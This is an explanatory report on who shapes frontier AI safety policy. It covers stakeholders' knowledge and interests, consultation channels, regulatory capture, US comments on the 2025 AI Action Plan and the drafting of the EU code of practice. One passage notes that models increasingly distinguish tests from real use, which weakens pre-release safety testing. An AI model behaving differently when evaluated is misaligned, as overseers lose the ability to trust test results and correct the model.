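# Who takes part in making safety and security policy for frontier AI

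## Who has a stake and how their views reach government

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. These models write software, analyse documents and answer scientific questions, and they carry out long tasks with little supervision when a developer connects them to other tools. Attackers can use the same abilities. Advanced AI security policy consists of the laws, executive orders, codes of practice and supervisory measures that governments use to try to prevent severe harm from frontier AI, including harm from cyberattacks.

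Safety and security policy for frontier AI takes many legal forms. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions and treats each one's policy as a portfolio, because looking only at the best-known law would miss much of the rest. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and relies heavily on executive policy and agencies' existing powers. A policy's legal form largely determines how outsiders can influence it. A federal agency must normally invite public comment on a proposed rule, while a president can sign an executive order without consulting anyone.

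In frontier AI policy, a stakeholder is a person or organisation outside government that is affected by a policy or has knowledge or powers the policy needs. Officials depend on stakeholders more in this field than in most others.

### What officials do not know

Some of the information officials lack is about the models themselves. Developers know what data they used for training, what safety problems came up and how a model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. They have some good reasons, such as keeping the models secure. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders cannot simply build their own because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing at about 3.5 times a year, the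 largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Giving an agency a copy of the model would remove only part of the developer's advantage. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of legal disputes, lists seven advantages that AI developers and deployers hold over outsiders. Access to models and data gets most of the attention, but the list also includes expertise, computing power and engineering tools. An agency without these could do little with the copy.

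Legal powers do not always get regulators the information they need. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), to show that a law applies, a regulator may need to know how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do and how its developer uses it. But the regulator cannot compel the developer to disclose these facts until it has shown that the law applies. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues for mandatory reports and whistleblower protection, warns that where no reporting duty exists, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed.

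Officials also know little about what a model could damage. A bank knows which of its payment systems run on decades-old code, which suppliers it shares with competitors and how many hours it could stay offline. AI companies do not know this, and an AI agency is unlikely to either. A small number of models now support applications in finance, healthcare and education, so one fault can spread through all of these applications. Bengio and colleagues note that both developers and regulators struggle to track where a model is used. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) traces the chain from the model through computing power and applications to deployment, and finds no organisation that holds all of it.

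Hiring technical staff would only partly fill the gaps in what governments know about AI, if Dickinson (2026) is right. *Law Proofing the Future* distinguishes a shortage of technical staff from a shortage of knowledge about how users behave, how firms adjust a system once it is running, and what trade-offs firms make. New recruits would lack this knowledge too, because it is local and hard to write down. Dickinson sees this as a reason for legislators to leave new technology mostly to the courts and to general law. That seems too hasty for harms that a later lawsuit cannot repair. Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench bad rules and waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed. Consulting the people who have this knowledge makes early action better informed, though they all have interests of their own.

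### The groups, what they know and what they want

Model developers know the most about the models and have the most immediate commercial interest in the rules. A delayed release costs them revenue at once, whereas much of the harm from an accident or an attack would fall on other people. Some developers will therefore resist any duty that slows them relative to rivals, while others will welcome duties they already meet. Dickinson argues that dominant firms promote standards copied from their own internal practices, present these as best practice, and know that competitors with other designs or less money will struggle to comply. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and legislators who are short of time can borrow from these documents. Dickinson also cites OpenAI's March 2025 letter to the White House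 science office, in which the company recommended banning models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor.

Firms that deploy models in their own products see how customers use the models, where they fail in ordinary work and what breaks when a supplier changes or withdraws one. Lawsuits and interruptions in service could hurt these firms. Their advice will tend to favour shifting duties to developers and keeping access cheap and steady. They also do not necessarily speak for the people their products affect. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. They found that commercial priorities, such as customer value and legal compliance, drove most of the stakeholder consultation that firms do. Most respondents came from a paid online panel, so the finding is only a fair indication.

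Banks are critical infrastructure operators, as are hospitals and the companies that run power grids. They know their own weak points and would take some of the first losses from a serious cyberattack. They also have a use for models that can find software flaws automatically, an ability that defenders need but that gives governments reason to restrict a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes schemes that would keep access open for infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries even when general access closes. A bank may therefore favour early access for banks when it advises government, and it may be less than frank about its old systems because its supervisor is listening. Finance also has a stake as an owner. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the biggest pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and asset managers have trillions tied up in frontier AI. A rule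 that slowed AI companies could protect a bank's payment system but hurt the portfolio its asset-management arm runs.

Insurers, and the reinsurers who insure them, know what past incidents cost and which precautions their customers take. But claims records are least useful for the rare, very large losses that frontier AI policy mainly addresses. Insurers and reinsurers fear accumulation, in which many claims arrive at once, for example because thousands of policyholders use the same faulty model. Insurers can reduce risk through premiums and conditions of cover, but they can also protect themselves by excluding AI losses from their policies, which gives them less reason to care about prevention. They would gain from rules that require customers to buy cover and from public money to cover the worst losses.

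Security firms investigate break-ins and sell protection against them. They often see a new method of attack before any ministry does. Their estimates of the threat need checking, because fear of attacks helps them sell their services. Like banks, they have an interest in privileged access to restricted models.

Academics and independent evaluators, the organisations that test models without selling them, know how far to trust a test. This knowledge is scarce because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and safety testing before release has become less reliable. A disaster would harm these groups less than it would harm a bank, but they can lose access to models. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get the next model early. Both groups also stand to gain work from any law that requires outside testing. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues,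 2026) reviews earlier work that accuses AI firms of concentrating control over data and computing power, funding academic research and sponsoring academic events, much as tobacco and fossil fuel companies once did.

Civil society groups and unions hear from people whom a system has harmed and workers whose jobs it is changing, often well before official statistics exist. Those people bear the losses, but the organisations answer to members and donors, whose priorities may differ from everyone else's. In their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss observe that unions and activists may value goods such as safety more than the general public does, and that they too can influence rules to serve their own interests.

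The last group is the wider public, which would absorb whatever losses the other groups pass on. People know how they want to live with these systems and how much risk they will accept, but few know enough to comment on a draft rule. Each person also has little to gain from commenting, while a developer has a great deal. *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* argues that influencing national policy takes the capacities of organised groups, which individuals acting alone do not have. Government mostly hears from the public through campaigns, whose organisers choose the message.

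### Four questions for deciding who should take part

Officials cannot consult everyone with equal care, so they need a way to decide which groups to consult most carefully. The test used in the cases below is a working tool made for this purpose and has no legal standing. It consists of four questions about a group.

1. Does it hold information that government lacks?
2. Would it bear losses?
3. Must it carry the policy out?
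4. Would it otherwise go unheard?

Any one of several reasons can justify involving a group in making policy, but each supports a different role. A group with information that government lacks should be able to give evidence, preferably where others can check it. Groups that would bear the losses have a claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable, but having information does not by itself give a group that claim. A group that must carry out a policy should see the draft while the text can still change, because unworkable duties tend to show up in the detail. Officials need to seek out groups that would otherwise go unheard, because an open invitation will probably not be enough.

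Developers hold information and must carry out most of what governments decide, so they are very likely to be heard. The public is in nearly the opposite position, with little information, few decisions to carry out and a greater risk of going unheard. Banks are harder to place because a bank talks to its own supervisor all the time, but the officials who write AI policy may work elsewhere in government and may never have met anyone from its security team. Whether a bank is heard therefore depends on which officials write the policy.

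This reasoning overlaps with what other bodies recommend. Kallina and colleagues analysed 56 guidance documents on responsible AI and identified five benefits of involving stakeholders: a better balance of decision power, a better grasp of the setting where a system operates, earlier warning of risks, more understanding and trust, and public scrutiny. The documents concern how AI systems are built and only partly how they are governed. These benefits also don't help an official judge how far to believe a witness, and a group can pass all four questions and still give slanted advice.

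### The channels

How a view reaches officials affects what they hear and whether others can find out about it. The table sets out the main channels, using US law where rules differ between countries.

| Channel | Who can enter | What record remains | Must officials answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comment on a proposed rule | Anyone | Usually a public docket | The agency must consider comments before the rule is final, and courts expect a reply to significant ones |
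| Request for information | Anyone | Usually a public docket, though agencies do not post every submission | No |
| Formal advisory committee | Members whom the agency appoints; US law calls for a balanced membership | Charter, membership and minutes; most meetings are open | No duty to follow the advice |
| Code drafting group | Participants whom the organising body admits | Successive drafts, if the body publishes them; who argued for a change may stay unclear | No general duty; the drafters may explain changes |
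| Standing forum | Members whom the authority chooses, often firms it supervises | Members' names and minutes, if the authority publishes them | No |
| Private convening | Firms that officials invite | None required; sometimes press reports | No |
| Lobbying and campaign money | Anyone with staff or money | Lobbying registers and election filings, with gaps | No |

Written comment on a proposed rule is the only channel that is open to anyone and that officials must consider. Under the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and must consider them before it issues the final version. A request for information often uses the same public website, but it comes before any proposal and does not commit the agency to anything. Agencies do not always publish the comments they receive, and Tran and colleagues had to use freedom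 of information requests to get 146 that had not been made public.

Taking part in a consultation also doesn't guarantee influence over the result. In May 2024 Partnership on AI, in *Meaningful AI Policy Requires Inclusive, Multistakeholder Participation*, criticized a group of US senators who held nine forums with witnesses from inside and outside industry, then published a roadmap that put innovation, the industry's priority, first. More than a dozen civil society groups responded with a shadow report. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies, academics and civil society together, arranges consultations itself and so has an interest in the remedy it recommends. Still, the episode shows that a long witness list is weak evidence of a balanced result, and changes to the policy text are better evidence.

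Campaign money acts at an earlier stage, by influencing who is elected to write the laws. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and it favours lighter regulation of AI. It had $31.5 million left at the end of June 2026 after giving $20 million to two affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given it $12.5 million each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was another donor. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety, received $20 million from Anthropic, so the AI industry funded both camps. Groups without such backers had far less. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that tech workers support, reported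 nearly $400,000, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Donor disclosure is also uneven. Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that need not disclose its donors, according to the tracking project Citation Needed. Innovation Council Action is also a 501(c)(4), and it had the backing of White House adviser David Sacks and planned to score lawmakers on their support for the president's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

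### Capture

Any system that relies on the regulated for knowledge invites the suspicion that they end up running it. Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. The idea goes back above all to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. (Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on the article.)

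Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. He hypothesizes that any industry with enough political power will seek control over entry by rivals. His example is the US oil import quota, which cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. Refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to split a cash subsidy with every new entrant. Voters seldom stop such policies, because each loses little and following the issue takes effort. For frontier AI, the comparable benefit would be a licence or testing requirement that the largest developers can afford but a newcomer cannot.

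Neighbouring industries also try to influence regulation. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a 14,000-pound load on trucks that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railways. Comparing the states, Stigler found looser limits where more farms owned trucks, where railway hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where the roads were better. Farmers and railways both influenced the rules on trucking, and there is no reason to expect banks, insurers or security firms to be more passive about rules on AI.

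*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) defines information capture as the "excessive use of information and related information costs" to gain control over regulatory decisions. US law requires agencies to consider everything they receive but does nothing to make participants keep their submissions short, so well-funded parties send comments, memoranda, follow-up letters and petitions. Groups with less money run out of time or expertise and drop out. The agency then loses scrutiny that might have identified which information matters, and is left with one side's account. Wagner stresses that this can happen when officials are determined to resist pressure, and even when the dominant party is not trying to manipulate anyone. Frontier AI seems susceptible to information capture because outsiders often cannot check technical claims at all. However, Tran and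 colleagues examined what commenters on US AI policy cite and found little support for the view that public comments alone produce information capture.

Carpenter and Moss define capture more narrowly. Under their definition, regulation must move repeatedly or consistently away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A developer that overwhelms an agency with technical detail in good faith could therefore count as capture for Wagner but not for them. To prove capture, they require a model of the public interest that evidence could refute, a shift in policy away from that interest, and intentional industry action that plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Showing that a rule benefits an industry meets none of these conditions, since nearly every rule benefits somebody. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the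 same book, Carpenter lists other reasons a rule might match an industry's wishes, including ordinary representation and the possibility that the industry and the public want the same thing.

Carpenter and Moss also reject the idea that capture justifies abolishing regulation. What they call weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no rule; only strong capture eliminates the benefits. Dickinson, who follows Stigler, treats the danger of capture as a reason to write fewer rules for AI, but on Carpenter and Moss's view it could equally be a reason to involve different people in writing them.

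The public interest may be the hardest part of their standard for capture to establish in AI policy. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking to the statutes a legislature has passed, but these are often missing where policy rests on executive orders and voluntary codes. OpenAI's letter requesting a ban on DeepSeek proves that the company asked for a policy that would have suited it. To call a resulting ban capture, one would still have to show that the request helped bring it about and that the public was worse off as a result. Officials may have had their own security reasons to distrust a Chinese developer.

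## Written comments to US federal agencies

OpenAI sent its letter about DeepSeek in reply to a public call for comments, which more than 10,000 people and organisations answered. The government published the responses, so anyone can compare what a company, trade body or campaign group requested with what officials then wrote, which few other channels allow.

### How a comment reaches the final text

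A federal agency normally begins a binding rule by publishing a draft in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and setting a deadline for comments, which most people send through regulations.gov. Agency staff read the comments and decide whether to change the draft. They then publish the final rule with a non-binding preamble that explains their reasons. The agency must respond to significant comments when it issues the final rule, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026).

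Generally, a comment is significant if it raises a point that could change the decision. An agency can safely pass over a thousand letters that only call a rule bad, but it takes a legal risk if it ignores one letter showing that nobody can meet the deadline. Opponents can sue, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency arbitrarily disregarded the record. The statute itself demands very little, with only "a handful of vague references" to public comment, according to the law review article *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake*. Agencies respond to significant comments mainly because they could be sued if they don't. An agency need not side with the majority or accept a good argument, provided that it explains its decision. Agencies also sometimes skip the comment period, as six science agencies did for 182 of roughly 600 final rules in early 2025, according to *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025).

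When an agency issues a request for information, commenters have no draft to correct, and they usually have no final rule to challenge in court if officials ignore them.

### The AI Action Plan consultation

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days. On 6 February the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) invited comments on behalf of the White House science office. Respondents had 37 days, and each could send one submission of up to 15 pages. The page limit partly protected officials from the volume of paper that worries Wagner.

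Officials had already stated in the notice that the plan was meant to sustain "America's AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private firms. Anyone who thought developers needed more requirements was therefore arguing against the plan's purpose. Officials promised only to consider the comments.

Respondents also had to state that their responses contained no confidential or business-proprietary information. This was sensible for documents that would go online, but it excluded much of what officials most need to learn from firms, such as details of a bank's weakest payment system or a developer's confidential test results. Because respondents had to let the government reuse their text without attribution, it is hard to tell whether a passage in the plan came from one of the responses.

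NITRD, the federal research office that collected the responses, published 10,068 of them after removing duplicates. Individuals sent more than 9,000, while companies, non-profits, academics and non-federal governments sent 755, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In an Australian consultation on AI, individuals made up only 36% of respondents. *Lost in Translation* (2025) attributes such differences to outreach, the design of the consultation and what worried people in each country.

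The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. The plan is advisory, but President Trump issued three executive orders alongside it that bind federal agencies.

### What three groups requested and what the plan contained

OpenAI wanted a ban on DeepSeek's models, but the White House chose a milder measure. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, tasks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with studying frontier models from China and publishing evaluations where appropriate. The center is part of the federal standards agency NIST. OpenAI had also asked for room to train its models on copyrighted work. The plan leaves copyright out, as IAPP noted, but in the speech announcing it, President Trump argued against enforcing copyright so strictly that it inhibits innovation.

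*ABA offers policy recommendations for proposed AI 'action plan'* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) lists four requests from the American Bankers Association (ABA), the main US bank trade body. The most ambitious was for Congress to pass a law on AI risk management that would override state requirements. The White House left legislation out of its plan and instead put pressure on the states through federal agencies. It directed agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and the Federal Communications Commission to check whether state laws interfered with its work. *ABA urges federal regulation of AI, level playing field for financial services* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the ABA was still asking Congress for a federal framework that would preempt state laws.

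The ABA also wanted bank regulators to update their guidance on model risk, which covers how banks check the models they rely on, and to take comments first. The closest match in the plan seems to be a general pledge, described in Mondaq's *With New Action Plan, White House Launches AI Space Race*, to rescind or revise regulations that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The ABA's third request was for agencies to define the outcomes they want and let firms choose how to manage the risk. The ABA did better on its fourth request, for voluntary standards, because the White House gave NIST a large role in standards and evaluations. But many other organisations had also praised NIST's existing framework, so the ABA can claim little credit.

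Other financial trade bodies made similar arguments. SIFMA's *Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a letter on behalf of securities firms and asset managers, argued that existing law covered every risk anyone had identified from financial firms' use of AI. The ICBA (2025), which represents community banks, asked officials to include its members in policy discussions. These groups wrote mainly as users of AI who wanted fewer conflicting rules. Neither SIFMA's letter nor the ABA's four requests addressed the possibility that attackers would use AI against banks.

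The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, wanted NIST to keep developing voluntary standards for managing AI risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*. NIST continued that work, but the White House told it to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, the main voluntary guide. IAPP found that few of the organisations that commented had made "woke AI" a priority, so the idea for these deletions probably came from the administration itself.

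IAPP compared all 755 organisational responses with the White House's plan. The plan includes common requests for AI education, more energy for data centres and public-private collaboration. It leaves out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses, which were also among the most common requests. Nearly all of the individuals who responded wrote about copyright, sending over 9,000 letters on the subject, but the plan does not mention it.

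Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to find the main topics in the submissions and in the plan. They concluded that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and that individuals' concerns are less represented. The administration had announced a business-friendly aim before it asked for comments and might have written much the same plan without them, so this finding does not prove that business comments influenced the plan.

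Businesses also wanted different things from one another. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to sort the full set. Frontier developers and internet platforms tended to want faster development with less regulation, whereas older suppliers of business technology put more weight on responsible use. Hardly any technology companies argued for safety, though Anthropic did. Their comparison of industry with civil society calls for some caution because they counted trade associations and non-technology companies such as JPMorgan Chase as civil society.

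### Who supplies evidence in AI comments

The Action Plan was one of many federal consultations. To study comments on AI more broadly, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register and found 208 possibly relevant dockets, the public files that hold a notice and the comments on it. They kept 40, from ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These 40 dockets contained 13,698 comments.

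The researchers then removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier work had found little substance in comments of that length. Individuals had written 8,327 of these, or about three-fifths of the original collection. Most of the other short comments were form letters. After the researchers also removed unreadable files, supplementary attachments and near-identical campaign letters, 2,664 comments remained. The filter makes sense for a study of citations, since a one-page letter seldom has footnotes, but it means the results describe organised and fairly professional commenters and show very little about the public.

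Tran and colleagues sorted the remaining commenters into six types: businesses, trade associations and coalitions, civil society organisations, universities, government bodies and individuals. To sort the organisations, they used an AI tool that assigned official industry codes and was right for 84 of 100 organisations in a test. They used another language model to extract the citations. They classified 26,540 cited sources across all the comments, and just over half were websites.

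Long comments naturally cite more, and some organisations comment again and again. The researchers dealt with both problems in a regression for count data (a negative binomial model), which has roughly this form:

log(expected citations) = baseline + commenter type + 1.26 × log(length) + organisation + docket

The length term adjusts for word count, so a university and a business can be compared as if their comments were equally long. Its coefficient of 1.26 implies that doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4. The last two terms account for the habits of particular organisations and for dockets that attract more citations than others. The table's right-hand column multiplies each ratio by the model's baseline of 4.01 citations for a business comment of typical length.

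| Commenter type | Citations relative to business | 95% interval | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | reference | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |

Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses in comments of equal length. The top four groups did not differ reliably from each other after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

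The groups also favoured different kinds of source. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses (with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 4.6 to 14.6 times). Civil society organisations cited every kind of source more than businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at over three times the rate of businesses, but their rate of citing research did not differ reliably from that of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write from experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. That would make a comment from a body such as the ABA more useful to an agency drafting a rule than a comment from any one bank.

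About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not vary reliably by type of commenter. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited something their own organisation had produced, but 38 commenters accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Self-citation did not differ reliably between types of commenter, although the researchers had expected businesses to stand out. Their method may miss self-citations to websites more often than those to research papers, which would make universities appear to cite themselves more, relative to other commenters, than they do.

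Tran and colleagues doubt information capture because of these results, but the evidence is rather weak. Wagner is concerned about volume, and a model that holds length constant leaves out differences in volume. A low citation count also does not show that a firm has no information advantage, because a developer that describes its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite. An agency will find such a claim harder to check than one with a footnote.

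The study also measures only what commenters supplied. Many of the consultations have not led to a regulation, so the researchers could not use final rules to test whether well-sourced comments had more effect than poorly sourced ones.

### What comments change

Research on other fields of regulation gives a better idea of influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, analysed over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules, while other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage, and the rules in this one are now more than two decades old, but it still gives serious reason to think that a procedure formally open to everyone can favour business.

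Citations in a rule's preamble are a poor guide to which commenters influenced the rule. In *Hearing, not heeding* (2026), Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and tracked changes in the binding text separately from the preamble. About two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

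Love's result is compatible with the Yackees' finding, because businesses can lose most of their individual arguments and still win more often than anyone else. Some commenters want a draft to stay as it is, and they succeed when nothing changes. But Love's result does undermine the use of citations as a measure of influence. Kinnard (2026), for example, found that the Securities and Exchange Commission responded more to high-quality comments from members of Congress than to powerful members, but measured response by whether the final rule cited them. Agencies might cite detailed comments more often only because they see more need to answer them.

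Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, matched 70,075 comments to individual obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, in 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. However, the difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive within any one rulemaking, so it may largely reflect that some rules attract both more comments and more revision. Most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on. The EPA revised obligations with at least one opponent about as often as those with at least one supporter.

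Some of the unexplained revisions could come from officials reconsidering on their own, and others from private conversations. Yackee (2014) points out in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* that interest groups may shape a proposal, or keep it off the agenda, before the public sees a draft. The agency may have already made the decisions that matter most to a commenter by the time the comment period opens.

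*When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. In work discussed on a Niskanen Center podcast, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies respond more to coalitions that include different kinds of organisation. A joint comment from banks, security firms and consumer groups might therefore do better than separate letters.

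A comment is most likely to succeed when an agency has published a draft and the commenter can point to a provision that will not work. This favours groups that must carry out a policy, because they can see the practical faults and can pay someone to write them up. A bank, for example, has a fair chance of getting an unworkable reporting deadline changed, and if the agency ignores the bank's comment, it may still be useful in court. Comments do much less for people who would bear the losses but have no technical objection, as the artists and others who wrote about copyright in 2025 found. Comments also seem unlikely to reverse an aim the president has already announced. Because dockets are public, they are the wrong place to tell officials which systems an attacker could break.

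## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

Between November 2024 and March 2025, nearly 1,000 participants could comment on three successive drafts of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The companies that would have to follow the code also met its drafters in separate workshops. Outsiders had much more contact with the drafters than they do in US rulemaking, where a commenter usually sees one draft and writes to the agency once.

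The code adds detail to part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. Under the Act, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against attackers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, legislators added them late and under time pressure, and left much of the content to softer instruments such as the code.

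### What Article 56 says about taking part

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. The AI Office may invite all model providers to help draw up a code. Civil society, academia, other industries and independent experts "may support the process". A bank therefore has a supporting role, whether it builds a chatbot on another company's model or is only worried about attackers using such a model.

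Under Article 56, the AI Office must also aim for a code that takes due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties, including "affected persons". Providers have a stronger claim than others to take part in the drafting, but the article does not give their interests more weight in the code itself.

Providers do not have to sign the code. Those that do can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while the others must show this some other way. A voluntary code gives large developers leverage, because it would be of little use if none of them signed. The Commission also had some leverage, because it could give an approved code "general validity" across the EU, or write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

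### How the drafting worked

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited organisations and experts to apply. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) required organisations to be in the EU's Transparency Register, which lists lobbyists, and required model providers to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. A public consultation held at the same time drew more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs used the responses to prepare the first draft.

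The participants first met online on 30 September. The AI Office had set up one working group on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, which covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and companies' internal governance. It chose 13 independent experts, many of them academics, as chairs and vice-chairs. The chairs wrote every draft, and the other participants could only respond. According to MediaLaws, they could answer online polls, send in questions, fill in a questionnaire about the draft or apply for one of about ten speaking slots at each meeting.

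Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, gives a less flattering account of the meetings. The two groups, which campaign against corporate lobbying, drew on interviews with insiders and on leaked lobby papers. Participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they liked. They could not unmute themselves and had no chat, so anyone who disagreed with a speaker could only post an emoji. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council requested the full list of participants but never received it, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

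Providers had all of these channels plus their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round, because the AI Office regarded them as the code's "main addressees". The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The AI Office promised to share minutes with everyone in the process to keep the workshops transparent, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) repeated that promise. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes.

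The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and drew 354 written responses. The chairs published a second draft five weeks later, on 19 December, and took comments until 15 January. The third came out on 11 March 2025, about three weeks late, with comments due by 30 March. The chairs missed the Act's deadline of 2 May and published the final code on 10 July.

Nearly everyone disliked the pace. The Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, objected in *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* that participants had only ten days to comment on the first draft and would have to read the second over the holidays. The short deadlines hurt campaign groups more than large developers, because many campaign groups had one or two people following the whole process, while a large developer could assign a different lawyer to each working group.

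### Outside evaluation

The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models may pose systemic risk. The first argument over it was about whether these providers should have to let outsiders test a model before release.

The first draft required third-party assessment. CCIA objected on its blog that legislators had already rejected this idea when they negotiated the Act, that developers had the most expertise themselves, and that very few outside bodies could do the work in time. Other industry representatives called the requirement unfeasible and feared that developers would, in effect, need a licence to release a model.

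In the second draft, the chairs added a decision tree that limited outside assessment before release to a residual set of cases, and they stated that such an assessment did not amount to "de facto preapproval". *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls this probably the most notable change in industry's favour. Organisations concerned with catastrophic risk still wanted outside assessment to be mandatory, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with them.

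They got much of what they wanted, because the final chapter makes outside evaluation the default. A provider must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is for a provider that searched early and could not find anyone suitable, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception seems to answer the complaint that few outsiders could do the work. It could become a large loophole if evaluators stay scarce, and providers can influence that scarcity through the access and fees they offer.

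### The list of systemic risks

The second draft contained a list of systemic risks that providers had to assess and a list of additional risks that they could consider. The mandatory list included loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination".

Google and Microsoft wanted large-scale illegal discrimination moved from the code's mandatory list of risks to its optional one. They made the request in identical wording in confidential papers to EU member states, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The chairs overseeing the drafting made the change in the third draft. Rights groups protested in an open letter, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "great concern".

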